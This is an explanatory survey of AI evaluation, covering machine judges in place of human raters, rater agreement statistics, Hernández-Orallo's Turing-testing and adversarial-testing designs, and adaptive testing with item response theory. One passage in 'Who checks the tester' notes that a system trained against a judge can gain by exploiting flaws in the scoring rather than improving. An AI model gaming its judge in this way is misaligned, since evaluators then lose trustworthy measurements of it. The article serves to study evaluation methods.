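# Automated discriminators in place of human judges in AI evaluation

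## How AI systems are judged, and which parts of the work can be automated

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how well. In most evaluations, the evaluator gives the system a set of items, scores each answer and combines the scores into a result. An item is one question or task, with whatever is needed to score it. If an item has a single right answer, the evaluator can store it in advance as an answer key and have a simple program do the marking. Human raters, people who score or compare the outputs of AI systems, usually mark answers that have no such key, such as legal memos or advice.

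Since about 2023, evaluators have increasingly used automated discriminators for this work. These are programs that distinguish one kind of output from another, such as good from bad. One that scores or compares answers is called a machine judge. Machine judges today are usually large language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these models can also write the questions.

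### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI released the GDPval test in September 2025 to measure how well language models do the paid work of professionals. The full test has 1,320 items from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each item includes a request, often with spreadsheets, drawings or other files to work from, and a professional's finished work. An average item takes a professional about seven hours.

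Before writing any items, the team chose what the test would cover. They picked nine large sectors of the US economy and, within each, the occupations that earn the most in total and are done mainly on a computer. To find those occupations, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort each occupation's listed tasks into digital and non-digital ones, so a model's output shaped the test's scope.

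Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the items from their own work. Language models screened each draft for flaws, such as a missing file or a task that looked as if it would take only five minutes, but the experts made the final decisions. Human reviewers went over each item about five times on average. Language models could do far more than screen, since they can draft both the task and the reference answer. But skill at writing items, solving them or checking solutions does not guarantee skill at the others.

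Next, the system under evaluation, called the testee, produces its answers. The researchers ran each language model three times on each of the 220 items that OpenAI made public.

Scoring then took over an hour of expert time per comparison. Three experts from the relevant occupation judged each answer by looking at the request and files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

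Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a grading model to imitate the experts, and its verdicts matched theirs nearly as often as the experts' matched one another's. They excluded 12 of the 220 items because the model could not grade them, in some cases because it had no internet access and in others because it could run only one programming language. They still recommend expert grading. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, replaced the experts with a model in its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. According to the article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare two models' outputs and record a win, a loss or a tie.

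Software combines the individual judgments into a score, using a rule that people choose. OpenAI's headline figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts rated the model's work above the human professional's. Artificial Analysis instead reports Elo ratings on its page for the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. This rating system comes from chess and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

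### Why human raters are the standard, and what they cost

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that test makers often limit themselves to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason scores can differ from what a system does in real work. Simple programs fail at grading open-ended answers. Older automatic measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that these counts often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity.

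Human raters notice these things, so evaluators commonly treat their verdicts as ground-truth labels, meaning scores that count as correct. This is most justified when the evaluation measures human preference. People's answers settle which of two chatbots people like better, whereas a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract clause would hold up in court is good evidence but could be wrong.

That evidence is expensive. In GDPval, an expert's first assessment of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which the researchers priced at $86. Each model requires 1,980 comparisons (220 items × three runs × three experts). At the first-time rate, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. That is probably an overestimate, because experts should work faster on items they already know. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected some 3,000 judgments of legal work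 from 51 lawyers. This took 242 hours of their time, which the team valued at $48,500, although much of it was unpaid. Oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

Machine judges cost orders of magnitude less than human judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand pairs. However, they were judging material such as student essays, which is much quicker to read than a GDPval deliverable.

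People also make mistakes when they tire, so *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) spread each expert's annotation work over 30 to 60 days. Spreading the work out may also make annotators less consistent. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for mixed or unclear cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row. The gap in time between the students' labels, rather than their labelling speed, explained the decline. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 where more than a day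 separated the first label from the last. The study links the widening gaps to coursework deadlines. The 0.98 could be inflated, because students who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together, although the set-up gave no student access to the others' labels.

Even fresh and well-paid experts disagree. On GDPval, two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. In the legal study, a lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66% of cases, though the lawyers were usually reading different versions of the answers. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real ambiguity. Most disputes over the Setswana tweets were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and political comment in Setswana is often so indirect or ironic that it could be read as either.

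### Three forms of machine judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges, and the three forms of judging it described are still the usual ones.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This works well when the answers differ only slightly, because the judge needs no absolute standard. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since comparing every pair takes 45 judgments per test item for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred.

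In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But the judge may give the same score to two answers of slightly different quality, and scores are likely to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives something to check the answer against. For mathematics, this can be a worked solution. In 20 trials, OpenAI's GPT-4, a strong model in 2023, accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one. For open-ended work, the reference is more often a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A legal rubric might give points for naming the relevant clause and deduct points for an invented case.

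Rubrics let anyone see where the points came from, but they leave out whatever their writers failed to think of. Yang and colleagues tested this on legal documents that a language model wrote at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared documents in pairs preferred the intended better one 67% of the time, against 54% for lawyers who scored with a rubric. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. Machine judges showed the same pattern. The result is weaker than it looks, because the better documents were also longer. After reversing which document was longer, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length.

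A judge's scores can also contradict its direct comparisons. Li and colleagues describe judges that score one answer 5 and another 4, then choose the second when comparing the two directly. A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Current tests use all of these methods. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, describes the October 2026 version of a widely read index that combines nine tests. None of the nine scoring rules mentions a human rater. In Terminal-Bench, the testee carries out tasks on a computer's command line, and automatic checks decide whether the result works, so no judge is necessary. HLE-Diamond consists of hard questions with known answers, and a language model only decides whether the testee's answer means the same as the known one. GDP.pdf uses a language model with a rubric, and AA-Briefcase combines a rubric with pairwise comparison.

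### Good items and good judges

Four terms from the theory of testing describe what an evaluator wants from items and judges.

An item's difficulty is how able a testee must be to have a given chance of success on it. In the high jump, difficulty is the height of the bar. A bar set at knee height or at three metres is useless for ranking jumpers, because either everyone clears it or nobody does.

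Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A well-printed line on an optician's chart discriminates well because people with good eyesight can read it and people with slightly worse eyesight can't. If the print is smudged, people with good eyesight often misread it too, so the line is a poor test of eyesight. Measurement theory has exact formulas for both difficulty and discrimination.

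Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight twice in a row.

A test is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written cooking exam may be reliable and still measure memory for recipes rather than the ability to cook.

Reliability is easy to check and easy to mistake for validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the example of a machine judge that always picks the first answer. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but unrelated to quality. Similarly, several raters can agree and still be wrong if they all respond to length or polish.

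### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The commonest way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with someone else's. Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It sounds self-explanatory, but it can be badly misleading, because two judges who pay no attention to the answers will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

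Chance agreement is the rate at which two judges would agree if each kept their own proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance rate, and a negative value means agreement below that rate.

Suppose that two raters each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%. By chance they would both pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. With 200 answers the verdicts look like this:

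| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 165 | 15 |
| First rater fails | 15 | 5 |

The first rater failed 20 answers, and the second rater failed only 5 of those. Random verdicts at the same failure rates would have overlapped on 2. This is a concern for anyone relying on these raters to catch bad answers, despite their 85% agreement. If each rater had passed half the answers, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

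Kappa, too, can mislead when nearly all verdicts fall in one category. Chance agreement then comes close to observed agreement, and a few changed verdicts can swing kappa widely, even below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it appears in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in which one rating dominated. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, raise the more basic objection that kappa measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, and both raters can make the same mistake. They recommend averaging the rates at which the judge correctly identifies good answers and bad ones when the correct verdicts are known.

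Agreement and kappa figures also depend on which cases they include. Norman and colleagues warn that a machine judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues built, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of this gap. If "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, since the 85% excludes comparisons that human raters called a tie and the kappa appears to include them.

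Machines can now replace people at nearly every step of an evaluation like GDPval. The decision to replace them depends on whether machines can produce better questions than people and when an evaluator can trust the machines' judgments.

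## The argument for replacing human judges with machines

In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo argues that machines should take over both writing test items and judging the answers. When AI systems reach human level on a benchmark, a standard set of items used to compare systems, researchers retire it and write a harder one. But people can only write or check items up to a certain difficulty, and AI systems are approaching that limit in one field after another. He concludes that the judge should be a machine that keeps learning as the systems it tests improve.

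The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, now called the Turing test. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a computer pretending to be a person, and has to say which is which. Hernández-Orallo objects to it as a measuring instrument because it rewards resemblance to people instead of intelligence, and because an open-ended conversation does not give repeatable results. He wants to replace both the human judge and the human reference that the machine has to match, for partly separate reasons.

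### Why benchmarks run out at human level

Relying on human judgment limits even tests that look objective. People labelled the images in CIFAR-10, a popular image-recognition benchmark. A program can beat the average person on it only because the average person sometimes disagrees with the labellers. If the program detected something the labellers had missed, the benchmark would count that as an error.

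Video game scores can go past human level, but beyond that point they mean little because the scale is arbitrary. One program reached the Pac-Man maximum of 999,990 points, nearly four times the best human score of 266,330, but that does not make it four times as good a player.

Hernández-Orallo finds more room to measure performance above human level in two other kinds of task. In image recognition, an evaluator can make items harder by adding noise or blur to pictures whose content is already known. In brain cancer diagnosis, an evaluator can check predictions against whether the patient develops cancer within, say, five years, whatever the doctors predicted, so the records could show that a system was better than every doctor.

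Researchers usually replace a benchmark once systems solve it. SuperGLUE followed GLUE, a set of language tasks, and SQuAD 2.0 followed SQuAD 1.1, a test of reading comprehension. Hernández-Orallo calls this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace", a term from the computational linguist David Schlangen. Some of the solutions are spurious, because systems often reach human-level scores through statistical quirks in the data, much as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was picking up cues from its questioner.

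The next step in the argument, that people can no longer keep up, has less support. Replacing benchmarks is a chore, but people wrote the replacements SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0, so these examples don't show that people have become unable to do it. On this point Hernández-Orallo mainly asks questions, such as whether people can still think of a chess position that defeats a computer, or an easy sentence that a computer mistranslates. Five years later, professionals could still write GDPval's tasks from their own work, and the recurring expense was judging the answers.

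### The cognitive-judge problem

Hernández-Orallo uses the term "cognitive-judge problem" for a failure to notice how much mental effort evaluation takes. Someone or something has to produce each test item and verify the answers, and neither task is the same as solving the item. Computer scientists already distinguish solving from verifying. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much quicker than solving one. Hernández-Orallo adds producing as a third task and points out that any of the three can be the hardest.

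Some tasks are easy both to produce and to verify. A program can scatter blocks at random in a simulated world and check whether an agent is still alive after 1,000 steps. A small maze that challenges a good navigation robot is harder to produce, but checking whether the robot gets out is still trivial. Similarly, someone must come up with a challenging conjecture, and proving it may be very hard, but checking the proof is usually easier than either.

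To test literary translation, an evaluator can take a poetic passage from a book, but judging the translation takes skill and time. To have a language model finish a new poem, the evaluator must write the opening and then judge the result, and both take effort. Hernández-Orallo also lists image captions, facial composites and travel routes as hard to verify. Anyone can see that a route reaches its destination, but showing that it is the best one means comparing it with many others.

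The route and the poem are hard to verify for different reasons, and this matters for Hernández-Orallo's remedy. Checking a route is laborious, but a program can do it because everyone agrees on what counts as the shortest route. For problems in which several agents must find paths at once, he proposes that a machine replace human experts in scoring the plans against measures of optimality, and learn to set harder problems. A translated poem has no such measure. He himself writes that a translation's quality depends on its having the same effect on its readers as the original has on native readers, which makes people's reactions the standard. A machine judge of translations could be cheaper or more consistent than human readers, but it is hard to see how it could be more correct than all of them.

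He also expects human judges to improve with training but eventually stop, because their mental resources, motivation and capability are limited. On the Turing test, later evidence supports him. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program simultaneously. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

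Hernández-Orallo suggests that machines can do better than human judges, citing studies in which programs inferred social media users' personalities more accurately than people did. Such programs can learn from users' answers to personality questionnaires, whereas a judge of poems can learn only from other people's opinions.

### Machine judges before 2020

*Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (Watt, 1996) was the first to propose a machine as the judge in a Turing test. Watt was interested in "naive psychology", the evolved faculty that people use to predict and understand one another, which also inclines them to see minds in whatever resembles a person. The inverted test examines the machine judge, which passes if it attributes minds as a person would, mistakes included. It should therefore distinguish a person from a crude program, but not from a program that fools people.

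The usual form of the reverse Turing test is the CAPTCHA, such as the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type. A program does the judging, nobody examines the program, and no human takes part as a reference. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) described an arms race in which each new kind of CAPTCHA led to better bots, and predicted that within 10 to 20 years CAPTCHAs would have to be so hard that people would need several attempts.

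The same paper proposed an "anytime" test for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. An evaluator could stop the test at any moment and still have a score, which would be more precise the longer the test ran. The items are small simulated worlds. In one example, an agent sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses one of three buttons. The button for the white ball earns two bananas, the one for the empty cell earns one, and the one for the black ball earns none.

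The test begins with the simplest worlds and very short time slots, since the agent could be anything. It moves to more complex worlds after a success and simpler ones after a failure, avoids repeating a world, and lengthens the slots until they suit the agent's pace. Ordinary adaptive testing also chooses each item based on the testee's earlier answers, but it estimates difficulty from how previous examinees did. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead derive a world's difficulty from theory, roughly as the length of the shortest program that could generate it, with an allowance for running time.

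The idea of a judge that learns came from *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016), which inferred the rules a swarm of robots was following from the robots' movements alone. One population of programs, the models, imitated the robots' behaviour, and a second, the classifiers, sorted samples of behaviour into genuine and counterfeit. A model's score was the share of classifiers it fooled, and a classifier's score was the average of its success rates on the two kinds of sample. An evolutionary procedure repeatedly improved both populations according to their scores, and the new programs were rescored each time.

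The method recovered the rules accurately, which the researchers could check because they had programmed the robots themselves. They also proved that a conventional method could not have done so, because it would look for the model that differed least from the robots on a preset measure, and for these swarms that model was not the right one.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, rest on the same idea. A generator network produces outputs such as fake photographs, and a discriminator network estimates how likely each picture is to be real. Training penalises the discriminator for its errors and rewards the generator for them. Hernández-Orallo shows three pictures of roosters from BigGAN, a large GAN. One is quite realistic, but another looks like conjoined twins, so training against a discriminator had not removed even gross errors.

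### Turing testing

Hernández-Orallo's first design, Turing testing, turns the training method of Turing learning back into a test. It has two players, a real entity and an imitator, and a machine discriminator. The discriminator sends a query to one or both players and uses the replies to choose the next query. It then decides which player is real. The organisers know the answer and can give the discriminator feedback on its errors so that it improves during the test. They may also give the imitator feedback, so that the two improve against each other. Turing learning aims to build both a good generator and a good discriminator, whereas a test mostly needs a good discriminator.

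All three systems may have learned about the world beforehand. During the test, the organisers have to control the systems' access to the outside world, or the discriminator could look up the imitator on the internet.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, explains that an interrogator who chooses the queries partly controls what evidence there will be, because they can pursue a surprising answer or return to an inconsistency. A detector that receives a finished essay has only the evidence in that essay. Hernández-Orallo gives an example of how much a single question can reveal. People trying to distinguish news articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, from human-written ones were right only 52% of the time. But when someone asked GPT-3 who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I.

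Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, ran an experiment close to a Turing test, with language models in all three roles. In each game, one model, the discriminator, questioned an unknown partner, which was either another copy of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it. They ran 2,160 games among nine models available in April 2026. The discriminators chose their own questions but started each game afresh, so they could not learn from earlier ones.

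In a smaller experiment, the researchers limited the number of turns. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time with one turn and 90% of the time with three or more. Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, a small model that Gemini still fooled almost every time.

People may not gain much from asking their own questions. Doing so seems to help only an interrogator that knows what to ask. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) collected 616 short text conversations in which students questioned a witness, either a person or a program, and then said which it was. They were right 64% of the time. Other participants from the same population who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

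### Adversarial testing

The second design drops the real entity used as a reference, leaving only a tester and a testee. Hernández-Orallo objects to the reference partly because it also serves as the target. Aiming for self-driving cars that drive like an average person makes little sense when engineers can measure accident rates, efficiency and pollution directly.

The testee tries to score well, and the tester tries to find the items that reveal most about the testee's ability. When an answer can only be right or wrong, these are usually items that the testee has about a 50% chance of getting right. A tester that only looked for items the testee fails could choose impossibly hard ones, which would reveal little.

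To see why, suppose the tester starts with even odds that a testee is strong or weak, and can choose among three items:

| | Strong testee passes | Weak testee passes | Overall chance of a pass | Chance that testee is strong, after a pass | Chance that testee is strong, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 99% | 95% | 97% | 51% | 17% |
| Well-matched item | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
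| Guessing a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only 3% of attempts at the easy item fail. A fail would be informative, but a pass hardly changes the estimate. Either result on the well-matched item changes the estimate a lot.

Information theory expresses this as entropy, the uncertainty about a result before it is known. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

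The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. On average, the tester can't learn more from a result than there was uncertainty about it.

A coin toss also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its result depends on luck, so the tester learns nothing about ability. An item must have the right difficulty and also discriminate between testees of different ability. A tester that aimed only for a 50% success rate might fill a test with badly worded questions that every testee answers at random.

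Without a reference, the tester also needs a scale for placing the testee. Hernández-Orallo therefore ties this design to tasks where an evaluator can say what makes one item harder than another, as with blurred images. He acknowledges that such measuring instruments had progressed little since his work with Dowe and others between 2010 and 2012.

### Telling systems apart and measuring quality

A discriminator in Turing testing detects differences, which may have nothing to do with quality. In an extreme case from one of Mitropolsky and colleagues' proofs, every copy of a model holds a secret password, so a copy acting as discriminator can expose any imitator by asking for it, however able the imitator is. Milder versions are common. For example, em dashes helped GDPval's experts recognise OpenAI's models, though they don't indicate whether a legal memo is sound.

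Hernández-Orallo largely accepts this. He expects that machines that really understood the world might still differ greatly from people, and that a Turing test would detect the difference. He therefore asks researchers to separate humanlike behaviour from intelligent behaviour. He considers Turing tests better suited to measuring likeness, and suggests using them to measure how similar people, animals and AI systems are to one another. Others also object to using humans as the standard. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, reports that an article in *Science* that August urged evaluators to stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person.

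Imitation games can produce a plausible ranking of ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues gave each model a score that combined how often it fooled others and how often it judged correctly. The resulting order matched the Artificial Analysis index except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, which is striking for a test with no set questions. However, the nine models ranged from the strongest of the time to the small Ministral 8B, and many demanding tasks would probably have separated them.

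In 88.5% of the games the researchers analysed, the discriminator asked at least one question about such things as its partner's identity, style or formatting. Only 7.2% of the games had questions about mathematics, science, logic or facts and none of that kind. The researchers then reran the games among three leading models and told the discriminators to ignore identity and style. Most results held, but some changed, especially when Claude was the discriminator.

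### How able the tester must be

Hernández-Orallo argues that a tester can be less able than the system it tests, because judging can be easier than doing. People can recognise a good musician, for example, without being able to play. A tester can also generate problems at random from known rules, so it has the answers without solving the problems. A CAPTCHA program has the correct letters because it distorted them itself. If testers had to be as able as the systems they test, nothing could test the strongest system.

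This works well for mazes, number series and toy worlds. It is harder for common sense, because the tester would need a model of some of the subtleties of everyday physics and psychology to generate the right situations. Hernández-Orallo thinks this is difficult but possible. He suggests that a tester without such a model could act as a learner, using its questions to find out how the testee's model works.

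Watt regarded the ability to tell people from machines as a criterion of intelligence, but Hernández-Orallo thinks a program might have this ability without being intelligent. He leaves open how much intelligence it takes to test intelligence.

Experiments since then suggest that being a convincing witness does not make a system a good judge. Rathi and colleagues ran Watt's inverted test by giving their 616 transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model that had played most of the artificial witnesses. It was right 49% of the time, much less often than the human judges. It judged 81% of the witnesses to be human, recognising 92% of the people but only 25% of the programs. It identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a program 84% of the time, but it took GPT-4o witnesses for people 95% of the time when they had been instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes.

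*GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, also found accuracy below chance. All these judges only read transcripts, so the experiments don't test Hernández-Orallo's design, in which the discriminator asks questions and learns. But the same gap appeared in 2026, when Mitropolsky and colleagues ran games in which models asked their own questions. GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine imitators, fooling the others 91% of the time. As a discriminator it was right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time.

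### Who checks the tester

Hernández-Orallo notes that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. The score alone doesn't show which. In Turing testing, the organisers know which player is real, so they can count the discriminator's mistakes even if no person could have spotted the imitator. In adversarial testing, they have neither the reference nor that knowledge, so they need another way to check whether the tester's verdicts are right.

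Many tasks have a ground truth against which a machine's verdicts can be checked, such as whether a robot leaves a maze or a patient stays healthy for five years. Evaluators can then trust the machine even on verdicts that people could not have reached unaided. But these tasks also have the least need for a sophisticated judge, because a simple check or a long enough wait reveals the outcome.

Hernández-Orallo's harder examples include a literary translation, the impact of a new logo and whether a robot has cleaned a house properly. He proposes that the judge improve by competing with the systems it tests. But competition does not ensure that its verdicts become more accurate, because a system that trains against a judge can gain as much by exploiting a flaw in the scoring as by doing better work. If the judge learns only from its own verdicts, nothing corrects the flaw. In the paper, Hernández-Orallo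 offers no solution to this problem and leaves open how to assess the intelligence of the judge and the tested system independently.

### What the paper left open

He also asks how much computing power a tester needs compared with its testee. Where checking is much easier than solving, the tester can be small and use little computing power, but researchers would have to work out the ratio for each domain.

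The choice of loss functions, the formulas that measure how badly a learning program is doing and so determine what it learns, is also unsettled. In Turing learning this is fairly simple, because the classifier is either right or wrong about where a sample came from. An adversarial tester would need a loss function that rewards informative items, and Hernández-Orallo expects researchers to try many versions, as they did with GANs.

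The adversarial design also needs measures of difficulty for each ability under test, and his later work has made most progress here. He co-wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. Its automated method uses 18 rubrics to rate how much an item demands of abilities such as reasoning and of knowledge in particular fields. It then rates each AI system on the same scales, according to how the system's performance changes as the demands rise. *ADeLe*, Microsoft Research's account of the project, explains that comparing a task's demands with a system's abilities can predict success on new tasks and explain past failures.

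## Choosing the most informative question: measurement theory and its tests on language models

The ADeLe method estimates an item's difficulty from its content. Item response theory, an older method from educational testing, estimates it from how earlier test-takers answered. The theory also has a formula for how much an item would reveal about a particular test-taker, which an adversarial tester needs to choose its next question. Computerized exams have chosen questions adaptively since the 1970s. The GMAT, an admission test for business schools, is a current example.

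### What one answer reveals

The two-parameter model describes a testee by an ability, θ, and an item by a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale. Testers usually set this scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the testees whose answers they used to fit the model. A testee whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success on that item. The chance rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases, and a larger value of *a* makes the curve steeper.

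Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates the testee on this scale. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it is the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the result. A steep slope helps because a small difference in ability then changes the chance of success a lot. Dividing by the variance allows for luck. The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1 − P), so

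I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4 when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5. Unlike entropy, Fisher information is zero for a coin toss, because a is 0.

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 1/0.3², or about 11.1 units. For a testee with an ability of 1, three kinds of item compare as follows:

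| Item | Chance of success | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | 50% | 0.56 | about 20 |
| a = 1.5, b = 3 | 5% | 0.10 | about 110 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 50% | 0.06 | about 180 |

The third item has exactly the right difficulty, but it discriminates so weakly that the second item is more useful, even though it is much too hard. For a test taker with an ability of 3, the second item would provide 0.56 units of information and the first only 0.10. No fixed set of items can be best for both test takers.

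### From one question to a whole test

An adaptive test repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the testee's ability from the answers so far.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Ask it and record whether the answer is right.
4. Update the estimate, and stop if it is precise enough or the budget has run out.

The estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. If every item has the same discrimination, a testee who gets 10 out of 20 items right has an estimated ability of 1 when the items all have a difficulty of 1, and 3 when they all have a difficulty of 3. Testers can therefore compare systems that answered different questions. When discriminations differ, each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, *a*.

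This rule fails at the start of a test. After a single correct answer, a higher assumed ability always makes that answer more probable, so no finite estimate is best. Testers avoid this problem by assuming in advance that abilities follow a bell curve. If the curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the items have a discrimination (a) of 1.5, the test begins with an item of difficulty 0. A correct answer moves the estimate to about 0.49, so the next item has a difficulty near 0.49. A wrong answer to that item lowers the estimate to about 0.13.

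*Are We Testing Too Much?*, a 2026 survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, treats choosing questions and deciding when to stop as separate problems. Some adaptive tests stop after a set number of questions. Others continue until the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a threshold, so that they measure every test-taker with about the same precision.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Developers save copies of a language model, called checkpoints, during training and test them to see whether it is improving. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive testing to this task. The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using the published results of 102 language models. They then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six other language models, for a total of 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and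 benchmark.

To find out where any improvement came from, they compared three methods. The first uses random items and reports the percentage correct. The second also uses random items but applies the response model to estimate ability from the answers. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the response model and also chooses the items adaptively.

They measured validity by how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests similar abilities. One such pair was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. This covers only part of what validity means, since two multiple-choice benchmarks can share the same weaknesses. For variance, they added up all the ups and downs of a model's score during training and divided by its net change, so a steadily rising score gets about 1. For saturation, they checked how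 consistently the score rose from one checkpoint to the next, with 1 meaning that it always did. With 100 items per benchmark, the averages were:

| Measure | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: distance in rank (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Variance: total variation (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
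| Saturation: rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that, in general, the response model produced most of the gain in validity and adaptive item selection produced most of the reduction in variance. The conclusion about variance doesn't fit their shortest tests. With ten items, the response model alone cut the variation from 29.0 to 18.2, and adaptive selection cut it further to 10.7. With 500 random items, the response model slightly increased the variation.

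The paper's most striking claim is that on MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking had higher validity and lower variance than random sampling with fifty times as many items. This presumably compares 10 items with 500, the smallest and largest numbers tested. But averaged across all six benchmarks, 10 adaptive items did slightly worse than 500 random ones, with a rank distance of 10.1 against 9.1 and a variation of 10.7 against 10.2. Fifty adaptive items beat 500 random ones on all three measures, so the evidence for a tenfold reduction in items is stronger. Adaptive testing reduced variance most on MMLU, where variation fell from 49.7 to 6.3 with 100 items for each method.

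Fifty adaptive items even did better than the percentage correct on the full benchmarks, though the comparison of variance is hard to interpret. The full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, more than double that of 500 random items, even though asking every question removes the noise from sampling. The measure itself may be responsible, because it divides by the net change in score and so becomes very large for a model that hardly improves.

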